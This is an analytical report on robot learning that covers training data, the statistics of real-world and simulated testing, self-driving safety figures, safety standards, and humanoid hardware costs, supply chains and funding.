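Human video mainly helps robots cope with unfamiliar conditions. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) increased the amount of human video from 100 to 50,000 hours, and one version of the model kept improving in new conditions while its success rate in familiar ones stayed at 87–89%. *UniWAM* (2026) mixed human video with equal amounts of robot data and found that the video helped only once the data reached about 1,000 hours.

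But *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) found that performance improved with each increase in human video, from 0 to 7,831 hours, on four tasks with 20 trials each. The researchers kept the robot data and the number of training steps fixed, so the extra video must have caused the gains. Every version was also trained on a substantial amount of robot and simulated data, which may explain why even the smallest amount of video helped.

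Varied training data doesn't automatically make a robot precise. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) treats variety and precision as largely separate, and cites Google DeepMind's RT-2 as an example. RT-2 learned from web data as well as robot recordings, which let it follow new and abstract instructions, but its physical skill was still limited by the movements in its robot data.

### Whether better algorithms reduce the data needed

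The amount of robot data needed for each new task has fallen sharply. Generalist AI reports that GEN-1 sometimes matches its predecessor, GEN-0, with a tenth as much task-specific data. GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data for each task in the table.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
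| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

These are the company's own tests on tasks it chose, and it says some other tasks don't reach 99%. GEN-1 also had nearly twice as much pretraining data as GEN-0, more compute and better algorithms, and the company hasn't published how much each one contributed.

Zheng and colleagues needed even less robot data. After pretraining on human video and the short stage with matched recordings, their policy learned to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, with 88% success, and reached 55% at unscrewing bottle caps. Without either of the two earlier stages, it failed. Most of the saving therefore came from replacing robot data with a much larger amount of cheaper human data.

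Xiaomi's comparison with π0.5, a model from the American company Physical Intelligence, has a similar limitation. Both models learned four new tasks from the same 36 hours of recordings, and Xiaomi's succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 40% for π0.5. But they had different pretraining data, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of better algorithms.

There is some evidence that data matters more than design. Xiaomi found that its models' errors in predicting movements depended more on the amount of data than on model size. A company on the 虎嗅 panel compared policies that choose movements directly with policies that first predict how the scene will change, and found no real difference once it had enough data. Patel and Han also found that data mattered more in their experiments with language models.

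A cleaner test would train old and new algorithms on the same robot data from start to finish, as researchers have done for language models. Without such a test, we can't tell how fast algorithms alone are reducing the total data needed. Three tenfold reductions would shrink Goldberg's gap from almost 900 million hours to almost 900,000, less than NVIDIA's collection of human recordings. The tenfold saving that Generalist AI reports applies only to learning a new task, and the company's pretraining dataset almost doubled in the meantime.

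## Testing robots in the physical world

A language-model developer can test a new model on thousands of questions at once and have the scores within hours, but each robot test takes as long as the task itself. If folding a shirt takes two minutes, a hundred trials on one robot take more than three hours, and someone has to crumple the shirt again after each one. Grippers wear out, cameras shift, and a bad policy can break the robot or injure a bystander. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared testing scheme in which a specially trained evaluator runs each new policy first, ready to step in before it does damage.

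### How many trials reliability takes

Suppose a robot fails at a task with probability *p*, and the trials are independent. The chance that it completes *n* trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. If that chance is below 5%, a perfect record is good evidence that the true failure rate is lower than *p*. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, when *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 trials therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. The table assumes that each trial takes three minutes, including the reset, and that the robots never stop.

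| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials | Time with one robot | Time with 100 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 15 hours | 9 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6 days | 1.5 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2 months | 15 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 17 years | 2 months |

A single failure raises the number of trials required from 3/p to about 4.7/p. A robot also needs to be much better than the standard to have a good chance of passing. One that fails once in 2,000 trials on average meets a standard of 1 in 1,000, but has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure.

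Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied the same formula to self-driving cars, treating each mile as a trial. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and 3 divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and the formula allows no deaths along the way. Other questions take far more driving:

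| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers (no failures) | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million |

The last row allows a 20% chance of missing a real improvement.

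The formula assumes that every mile carries the same risk, independent of the other miles, that test miles resemble ordinary use, and that the car stays the same. Software updates violate the last assumption. If each new version is treated as a new car, the mileage count restarts with every update, so faster software progress leaves less time to test each version.

In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a safety researcher objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything about a self-driving car except its mileage. The researcher argues that nobody would build one without good reasons to expect it to be safe, and thinks it more realistic to ask how much the miles driven add to that confidence. The researcher still concedes that strong safety claims are hard to prove.

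### How many trials robot studies run

Published studies of robot policies rarely come near these numbers. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, surveyed 13 recent papers and found that they typically ran 10 to 20 trials per condition and that none reported confidence intervals. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) gives the usual number as about 20 to 40, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) as 10 to 60. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, reviewed 113 methods for controlling robot hands and found that only 70 papers said how many trials a success rate was based on.

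If a robot succeeds in 15 of 20 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 91%. According to *Physical AI* (2026), telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials of each policy. By the same method, telling 90% from 91% takes about 13,500 trials of each, or 56 days of nonstop testing on one robot at three minutes a trial. Small improvements, which make up most research progress, therefore take a very large number of trials to detect.

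Success rates from different papers are also hard to compare. In Abuelsamen's survey, a grasp counted as successful in one paper if the robot held the object above the table for 20 seconds, while the requirement in another was half a second in simulation.

Better statistics can reduce the number of trials needed. Checking results as they come in and stopping once the answer is clear saves up to 32% of trials, according to *Physical AI*. Arkhangelskiy, who works for a robotics company, proposes comparing how long policies take to finish a task as well as whether they finish it. This method distinguished two pairs of policies with 25 to 30 trials per object, whereas detecting a five-point difference in success rates would take 600 to 1,500. But a difference in timing doesn't show that one policy is more reliable, and the method couldn't distinguish the two best policies. The best one took about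 seven times as long per item as a person operating the same robot.

A few groups test much more thoroughly. For *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), Toyota Research Institute ran 1,800 real-world trials, 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition. The operators didn't know which policy they were running. After the tests, the researchers found an error in how they had scaled the training data. A chatbot developer could correct such an error and rerun the benchmark automatically, but every repeated robot trial would need a robot and an operator.

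RoboArena spreads robot testing across seven universities. Evaluators choose their own task and setting, run two policies one after the other without knowing which is which, and record which did better. For the initial study, they made 612 comparisons and also scored the other five policies on each task, for a total of 4,284 trials. A typical earlier evaluation ran 44 trials per policy. The rankings became accurate after about 100 comparisons, but they don't measure how often a policy fails. Even 612 perfect trials of one policy would only rule out a failure rate above about 0.5%. All the universities also used the same type of robot arm, so the results may not apply to other robots.

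### How well simulated tests predict real ones

A developer can test a policy in a conventional simulator or in a learned world model, a neural network that predicts what the robot's cameras would show after each movement. Several groups have measured the correlation between simulated and real scores, where a correlation of 1 would mean that real scores rise in a straight line with simulated ones. *MolmoSpaces* (2026), *WorldComposer* (2026) and *X2Real* (2026) use simulated scenes, while *RoboWorld* (2026) uses a learned world model.

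| Work | Correlation | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| *RoboWorld* | 0.989 | Scores of 8 policies on RoboArena |
| *MolmoSpaces* | 0.96 | Results from 752 RoboArena trials of picking up objects |
| *X2Real* | 0.96 | Success rates on general handling tasks |
| *X2Real* | 0.84 | Total scores |
| *WorldComposer* | 0.91 | Success rates of 4 types of policy on 3 tasks |

Simulated testing is also cheap. RoboWorld needed 100 hours on an H100 chip to repeat the RoboArena evaluation for all eight policies, which would cost about $150 at the rough price of $1.50 an hour used earlier.

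These correlations are high enough to make simulation useful for choosing between policies, but they don't show that simulated failure rates are accurate. A simulator that gave every policy half its real success rate would still have a correlation of 1. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), scores in a learned simulator followed real ones closely but were slightly too high. A high correlation is also easier to get when some policies are much better than others. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that correlation can be unstable when policies perform about equally well, as they usually do when a developer compares a new version with the last one.

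Some simulators have only limited real-world evidence behind them. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) compared simulated and real results on one task with three policies. *PolaRiS* (2025) built six matching pairs of real and virtual scenes and ran 20 real trials per policy in each. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) used 16 to 27 trials for each version of a policy. Its simulator usually tracked whether a policy was getting better or worse during training, even where simulated and real success rates differed.

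Precise tasks are harder to simulate. X2Real's policies could make up for small simulation errors by retrying, but in precision tasks the consequences of each failure were too serious for retrying to work. Small choices by the tester also affect the results. Abuelsamen describes a set of two-handed grasps that succeeded 54% of the time in one simulator and half as often in another with lower friction. In Toyota's tests, robots were better at turning a mug upright in reality than in simulation, probably because the simulation stopped before they had finished.

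*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* proposes that developers combine a few real trials with many simulated ones. Even with unlimited simulation, the share of real trials this saves is at most about the square of the correlation between real and simulated outcomes on individual trials. A correlation of 0.5 saves up to about a quarter of the real trials, and 0.9 saves up to about four fifths. The correlations in the table compare average scores, which are easier to predict than single trials, so developers would probably save fewer trials than the table suggests.

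### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars have the longest testing record of any robot that learns. In 2009, Google started the project that became Waymo, and by 2015 its cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, usually with a trained person ready to take over. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin over the next four years. By the end of 2024, it had raised about $11 billion from its parent company, Alphabet, and outside investors, though that money paid for cars and operations as well as testing.

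Waymo says its fleet now drives over 4 million miles a week, so it covers the distance of those first six years in about two days. By June 2026, the fleet had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It also reports three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, 95% fewer than the expected 58.

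An independent study by IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers, supports the general picture. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police than human drivers did, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction in all reportable crashes varied from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, while Austin had too few miles for a reliable comparison. The researchers could not calculate rates for other companies because those companies don't publish their driverless mileage.

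Waymo has almost reached Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it still doesn't report deaths separately because it considers the mileage too low for a meaningful comparison. How much more it needs depends on how safe the cars are. If they reduce deaths by 80%, about as much as they reduce injury crashes, roughly 580 million miles would probably be enough to show that they are safer than human drivers, which Waymo would reach in about a year and a half at 4 million miles a week. If the reduction is only 20%, it would need 11 billion miles, or more than 50 years at that rate.

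Waymo's results also combine many versions of its software, because dividing the miles between versions would leave too few to assess each one. The comparison covers city streets but not motorways, and the cities have little snow. The figures show that the service as a whole has been safer than human driving under those conditions, but they can't show whether the latest update is also safer.

Simulation helps fill this gap by recreating dangerous situations that rarely occur on the road. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. Such tests would take decades on real roads and put people at risk. But these reconstructions only cover crashes that human drivers had, and a self-driving car might fail in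 ways that no person would.

It is hard to say how many road miles simulation has replaced. Waymo uses simulated tests to help decide whether new software is safe enough to release, then uses road data to check that decision. Simulation gave Waymo much more evidence before it put driverless cars on public roads, but measuring the reduction in crashes still took tens of millions of driverless miles.

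### Safety standards and approvals

The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has separate parts for the robot and for the complete installation. A company that installs a robot arm must assess the risks of the particular job, including the tool the arm holds and the people nearby. It can put the robot behind a fence or, if people share the space, limit its speed and force. This approach works well for a machine that repeats one task, but the risks would keep changing for a general-purpose robot that learned a new task every week.

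The usual way to make a robot arm safe in an emergency is to stop it and cut the power, but a two-legged humanoid without power may fall on someone. ISO has been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance. Another standard, ISO 13482, covers robots that assist people in daily life.

Approval rules depend on the machine and the place. In the United States, manufacturers don't generally need government approval before selling an industrial robot, though employers must keep workplaces safe. In the European Union, manufacturers must show that their machines meet safety requirements. From January 2027, new EU rules are due to require an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour can change through machine learning. California requires separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, testing them without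 one, and offering them to the public.

### What AI can speed up

AI can speed up much of the work around a trial. GPT-4o scored RoboWorld's simulated attempts, and language models sorted RoboArena's trials by type of task with about 95% accuracy. IIHS researchers had to read hundreds of crash reports by hand. The full study, *Rise of the machines*, calls this method unsustainable as fleets grow. Language models might do some of that reading. AI can also design tests, build virtual scenes and discard weak policies before anyone tries them on a robot. Robots that can put objects back themselves between trials would save much of the human labour.

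The physical part of a trial is much harder to shorten. If a robot pours water ten times as fast, the water will splash, so it is doing a different task. More robots allow more trials a day, so a company with a large fleet can measure quite low failure rates quickly, but it has to build and maintain the fleet. Some evidence takes time however many robots there are. Even with ten thousand cars, a company can't test in July how they will drive on snow in their home city, nor can it directly observe three years of wear on a joint in a day of testing.

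In a software feedback loop, the harm a failure could do matters as much as the speed of testing. If AI produced a better policy for parcel-sorting robots every week, a company could compare versions in simulation within hours, release the best one and count its mistakes in use. If a robot's failure could kill someone, the company would have to hold back each improvement until it had enough real-world evidence, or release it with weaker evidence.

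## Robot hardware costs and who can build capable robots

A company can copy a robot's control program for almost nothing, but each copy in use needs its own robot. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* estimates that the parts for one humanoid cost roughly $30,000 to $150,000. The industry's usual long-term target is under $20,000.

### Where the money goes

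McKinsey gives the share of each group of parts. The last column applies those shares to a robot with $50,000 of parts.

| Parts | Share of parts cost | Cost in a $50,000 robot |
|---|---|---|
| Actuators (the motors and gears that move the joints) | 40–60% | $20,000–30,000 |
| Cameras and other sensors | 10–20% | $5,000–10,000 |
| Onboard computing and control | 10–15% | $5,000–7,500 |
| Frame | 5–10% | $2,500–5,000 |
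| Batteries | 5–10% | $2,500–5,000 |

Cost breakdowns usually count hands under actuators and sensors, and hands use a lot of both. Tesla's Optimus has 28 actuators in its body and another 50 in its newest hands. *Understanding the Costs Behind Tesla's Humanoid Robot Optimus* (Miller, 2026) gives an estimate of $55,000 for the parts of an earlier Optimus, including $9,500 for the hands and $21,000 for the legs and related hardware. A buyer who needs only a bench-mounted arm doesn't pay for legs but still needs a hand or gripper. Fraunhofer IPA's *Renaissance of hardware*, which models the cost of cheap, mid-range and expensive humanoids, calls flexible hands the biggest bottleneck.

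Better software can directly reduce only a small part of a robot's hardware cost. Multiverse Computing shrank Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model by 60%, so that it runs on a small Nvidia computer with 8 gigabytes of memory, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*. But even if onboard computing were free, a humanoid's parts would cost at most 15% less. Software might save more indirectly if it could compensate for the lower precision of cheaper motors.

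### From a hobby arm to an industrial humanoid

Prices vary by a factor of about a thousand. The figures for the two arms are rough market prices.

| Machine | Approximate price |
|---|---|
| Hobby arm, built from an open design | $100–300 |
| Unitree R1, a small humanoid | From $4,300 |
| Unitree G1, a more capable small humanoid | $13,500 |
| Research arm | Tens of thousands of dollars |
| Typical Chinese industrial humanoid | $43,000–72,000 |
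| Agility's Digit, an industrial humanoid | $200,000 |

Unitree, the Chinese market leader, cut the starting price of its R1 humanoid from 39,900 yuan to 29,900 in June, according to Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026). A humanoid can now cost less than a research arm, but it can't do the same work. *Embodied AI*, a report by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, says Chinese humanoids still struggle with cables and small parts.

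Cheng's *What is the secret behind Unitree’s high gross margins?* reports that Unitree sold its humanoids for an average of about $24,300 in the first nine months of 2025, with a gross margin of 62.9%. That implies each robot cost about $9,000 to make, well below McKinsey's range. Unitree makes its own motors, gears and hands, and its cheaper models are small.

Agility, an American company, spends about $150,000 on the parts for each Digit robot. It aims to reduce this to $75,000 when it builds 1,000 robots a year and $30,000 when it builds 10,000, according to Sankar (2026), in *Agility Robotics*. To get from the first target to the second, the cost would have to fall by about 24% with every doubling of annual output.

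### Repairs, spare machines and operators

A customer who buys a Digit also pays $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance, according to *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026). Over five years, these fees bring the customer's total to about $400,000, twice the purchase price. Agility expects to spend about $15,000 a year servicing each robot, so five years of service would cost the company half as much as the robot's original parts.

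Customers can instead rent a Digit for $8,500 a month. Sankar calculates that a robot working one shift, five days a week, costs about $49 an hour, compared with $24 to $28 for a warehouse worker. The costs are about equal at 330 hours a month, or two shifts. An employee on $25 an hour who looks after five robots adds $5 to the cost of each robot-hour, but the company saves no labour if every robot needs its own operator.

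Breakdowns add to the cost because a customer needs spare machines. Suppose a warehouse needs ten robots at once, and each is out of service 10% of the time, independently of the others. With exactly ten robots, all ten are working at the same time only 35% of the time. With 13, at least ten are working 97% of the time, but the three spares cost $600,000 at Digit's price.

A Chinese brokerage cited by MERICS estimates that an industrial humanoid pays for itself at a price of 160,000 yuan ($23,000), based on two years of one worker's wages. The founder of UBTech, a leading Chinese maker, says humanoids in factories are half as efficient as people. At that rate, a robot working a single shift would have to cost 80,000 yuan to pay for itself, far less than the typical price today.

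### Where the parts come from

China made about 12,800 humanoid robots in 2025, around 90% of the world total, according to MERICS. Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global shipments in the first half of 2026 (TechNode, *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments*, 2026).

China's share of the parts is smaller and varies a lot. McKinsey's *China’s humanoid robot edge* estimates that China has 90% of the world's capacity for the permanent magnets in motors, 40% for precision bearings, 40% for position sensors and 30% for the electronics that drive the motors. Many of these parts also go into electric cars, so Chinese suppliers already make them in large numbers.

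Magnets give China the most leverage. Chinese export restrictions on magnets affected production of Tesla's Optimus robot in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Tesla is forming a team in China to work with suppliers of motors and sensors, Digital Today reports.

Chinese companies depend on foreign suppliers too. MERICS finds that Germany's Schaeffler and Japan's THK and NSK supply 90% of a type of ball screw used for precise positioning, and that most leading Chinese robot makers use Nvidia's chips and software. Robot makers everywhere may also run short of precision gears and force sensors. McKinsey explains that suppliers won't build factories for these parts until demand grows, which won't happen until the parts get cheaper.

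### Who has what

McKinsey put venture investment in robotics at $40.7 billion in 2025. *Physical AI funding cannot bypass deployment economics* (O’Shei, 2026) cites a lower PitchBook figure of $27.6 billion for robotics and related start-ups. The money, machines and data are all spread very unevenly.

| Group | Money | Machines and data | Results in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI laboratories | Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in one quarter | Large stocks of chips and strong general models | Near-perfect scores on simple simulated tasks |
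| Funded robot companies | Agility raised $465 million on listing | Generalist AI has half a million hours of data | Digit moved 100,000 boxes at one warehouse |
| Car makers | Income from selling cars | Tesla designs its own actuators and computing | Tesla is preparing to mass-produce Optimus |
| Chinese robot companies | Unitree raised $905 million on listing | Unitree has built 18,000 humanoids | Most of the world's humanoid sales |
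| Universities | Research grants | Shared arms, small humanoids and free data | New methods and independent tests |

Several AI labs are moving into robotics. OpenAI is hiring for it, and the *Financial Times* reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot are competing with Google DeepMind to build models for humanoid robots.

Investors value robot companies mainly for what they might do later. Physical Intelligence has no revenue yet but is in talks to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*). Skild AI, which also sells robot software, says its sales have passed an annual rate of $100 million. Genesis AI raised $500 million in November to develop its own robot hands, data-collection glove, simulator and model together (Voss, 2026, *Genesis AI Raises $500M to Rethink Robot Learning*).

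Agility had sales of $1.8 million and an operating loss of $140 million in 2025. Its robots have worked for more than 65,000 hours at nine sites. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) describes the warehouse where Digit, Agility's humanoid robot, moved 100,000 boxes. That is enough to measure a fairly low failure rate, but the published total doesn't include the failures.

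Unitree had built about 18,000 two-legged humanoids by August, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026). Unlike most of its rivals, it is profitable, earning 590 million yuan ($86 million) in 2025 before one-off items, according to Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026). But few of its robots do factory work. Research and education account for 73.6% of its humanoid revenue, and industry for only about 9% of sales, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*.

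Chinese start-ups also get public help with data. MERICS reports that large training centres in Beijing, Shanghai and Hefei coordinate data for them. A start-up that can use a public centre doesn't have to buy a hundred robots to train its first model. But companies' robots and software vary so much that recordings are hard to share. MERICS also reports that some local governments pay up to 30% of the cost of automation projects. A national fund and three regional ones have set aside 1 trillion yuan over 20 years for robotics and other new technologies.

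### What outsiders did with open robot models

Physical Intelligence has released the weights of its π0 and π0.5 models, so other developers can start from a policy that can already perform many movements. Outside tests show that this head start helps a lot, but the choice of model matters. In *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), π0 succeeded about 72% of the time on four household tasks with a real robot, including folding shorts and unzipping a bag. Its success rate fell by about 13% with unfamiliar objects. Two other open models, OpenVLA and RDT-1B, succeeded only about 13% of the time even under familiar conditions.

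*Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that OpenVLA did no better on the team's own UR5e, a common research arm, when run without further training. The team reproduced the conditions of the original training data as closely as it could, but the arm made much the same movements whatever the camera showed.

Physical Intelligence reports a better result on the same type of arm. Its newer π0.7 model folded clothes with two UR5e arms, though it had learned to fold only on much smaller, hobby-grade arms, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026). The model had already trained on UR5e arms for other tasks, so it didn't have to adapt to an entirely new machine. If outsiders can replicate this result, developers could collect much of their data with cheap arms.

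Getting an open model to attempt a new task now takes little data or money, but getting it to succeed reliably is still expensive. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), Galbot trained π0.5 to control simulated robot hands with 100 demonstrations for each of ten tasks. If each demonstration lasted 20 to 60 seconds, like the test attempts, the full set took about 6 to 17 hours. Recording that much on real machines would cost at most about $4,000 at the teleoperation rates calculated earlier. However, the adapted model scored only 44 out of 100 on average, even with credit for partly finished tasks.

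A model that has learned a task well can also fail after small changes. OpenVLA and π0 succeeded more than 90% of the time on a standard simulated test, but never succeeded when researchers moved the objects or changed the task. π0.5 succeeded 13% of the time under these changes. *OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr and colleagues, 2026) cites these results as a reason to try a different approach.

Physical Intelligence seems to agree that a good model isn't enough. In October, it began letting outside developers adapt its latest models and run them on their own robots. The company wrote in its announcement that construction, surgery and warehouse automation each require "an entire company". NVIDIA's newest open robot model, GR00T 2, came out only in December, too late for outside groups to have tested it much.

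### General AI models as robot controllers

Chu and colleagues gave an ordinary coding agent, running on Claude Opus 5, a simulated robot's manual and access to its standard control software. With no demonstrations to copy, the agent wrote programs to measure distances in camera images, move the arm and check the result. It succeeded 99% of the time on seven handling tasks, compared with 83% for programs written by human experts. It also succeeded 87% of the time on the altered tests that the open robot models had failed, but only 28% of the time on unfamiliar kitchen tasks with many steps.

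Galbot found a similar pattern with GPT-6 Astra, a general model. On ten simple tasks with a simulated arm, Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts and π0.5, a robot model, succeeded in 18. Neither had been trained on those tasks. With robot hands, Astra alone scored 17 out of 100, well below the adapted π0.5. Together they scored 62, with π0.5 supplying 88% of the movements and Astra correcting mistakes. Astra was good at deciding what to do, while π0.5 was better at controlling the fingers.

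Astra is also far too slow for some kinds of control. In a walking test, 30 seconds of movement took 250 calls to the model, averaging 40 seconds each. The simulator paused during each call, for a total of almost three hours, but a real robot would have fallen over. Even with the pauses, none of five attempts reached the goal.

General models spread quickly, so their ability to control robots may too. In *META-Robot* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 45% of tasks in a robot-control test, up from about 32% for Gemini 3 Pro, the best model in an earlier comparison. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a small and cheap model, reached 31%. A university can use such a model without collecting any robot data, but it still needs a robot to test whether a method that works in simulation also works in reality.

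### The case that software would loosen the physical limits

If general models can control robots with little or no robot data, a software-only singularity would improve robots as a side effect of improving those models. Automated researchers could also write better simulators, find ways to learn from fewer demonstrations and turn a slow model's decisions into training data for a fast one.

Astra would have to respond about 330 times as fast to control the walking robot without pauses. If response times improved 2.5-fold a year, Tadepalli's central estimate for AI efficiency, that would take about six years, or about eight months if software progress were ten times as fast. Both could take longer, because efficiency gains don't always make a single response faster.

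Humanoids are a small fraction of the world's robots. China produced 556,000 industrial robots in 2025, 43 times as many as humanoids. Most repeat one fixed task, but some could do much more with cameras and better software, and companies wouldn't have to wait for new factories to benefit.

The best results supporting this case come from simulation, which weakens it. Neither Galbot nor Chu and colleagues set out to study a software-only singularity, and high scores on simple tasks are little evidence that a robot can handle wet glass or work with worn gears. A direct test would be to run each new general model on the same real robots, with no new robot data, and measure how much the success rate rises.

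### The case that machines would matter more

O'Shei points out that a language model can reach users worldwide overnight, whereas a robot has to survive wear and avoid mistakes that stop a production line. O'Shei is writing about today's start-ups, but the argument would apply even more strongly if good software became abundant, because if every company had the same excellent policy, the one with the most working robots would get the most done.

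A large fleet also collects data much faster. If Unitree's 18,000 humanoids each recorded eight hours a day, they would produce a million hours of data in a week. A university with ten robots would need 34 years. But Unitree has sold most of its robots, so it would need its customers to share their recordings.

Chinese manufacturers could gain the most if software spread freely, because software is their main weakness and production is their main strength. American developers could try to prevent this by keeping their models private or by restricting robot chips. China could respond by withholding magnets and other parts.

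Owning robots wouldn't protect a company for long if its rivals could buy them too. At Unitree's average price, China's entire humanoid output in 2025 would have cost about $310 million, roughly 3% of what Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in a quarter. A leading AI company could easily afford a large fleet at today's prices, but it would have more trouble buying a million robots, because nobody can make that many yet. Unitree plans to reach 75,000 humanoids a year within five years. The lasting advantage would therefore belong to whoever controls the factories and the supply of parts.
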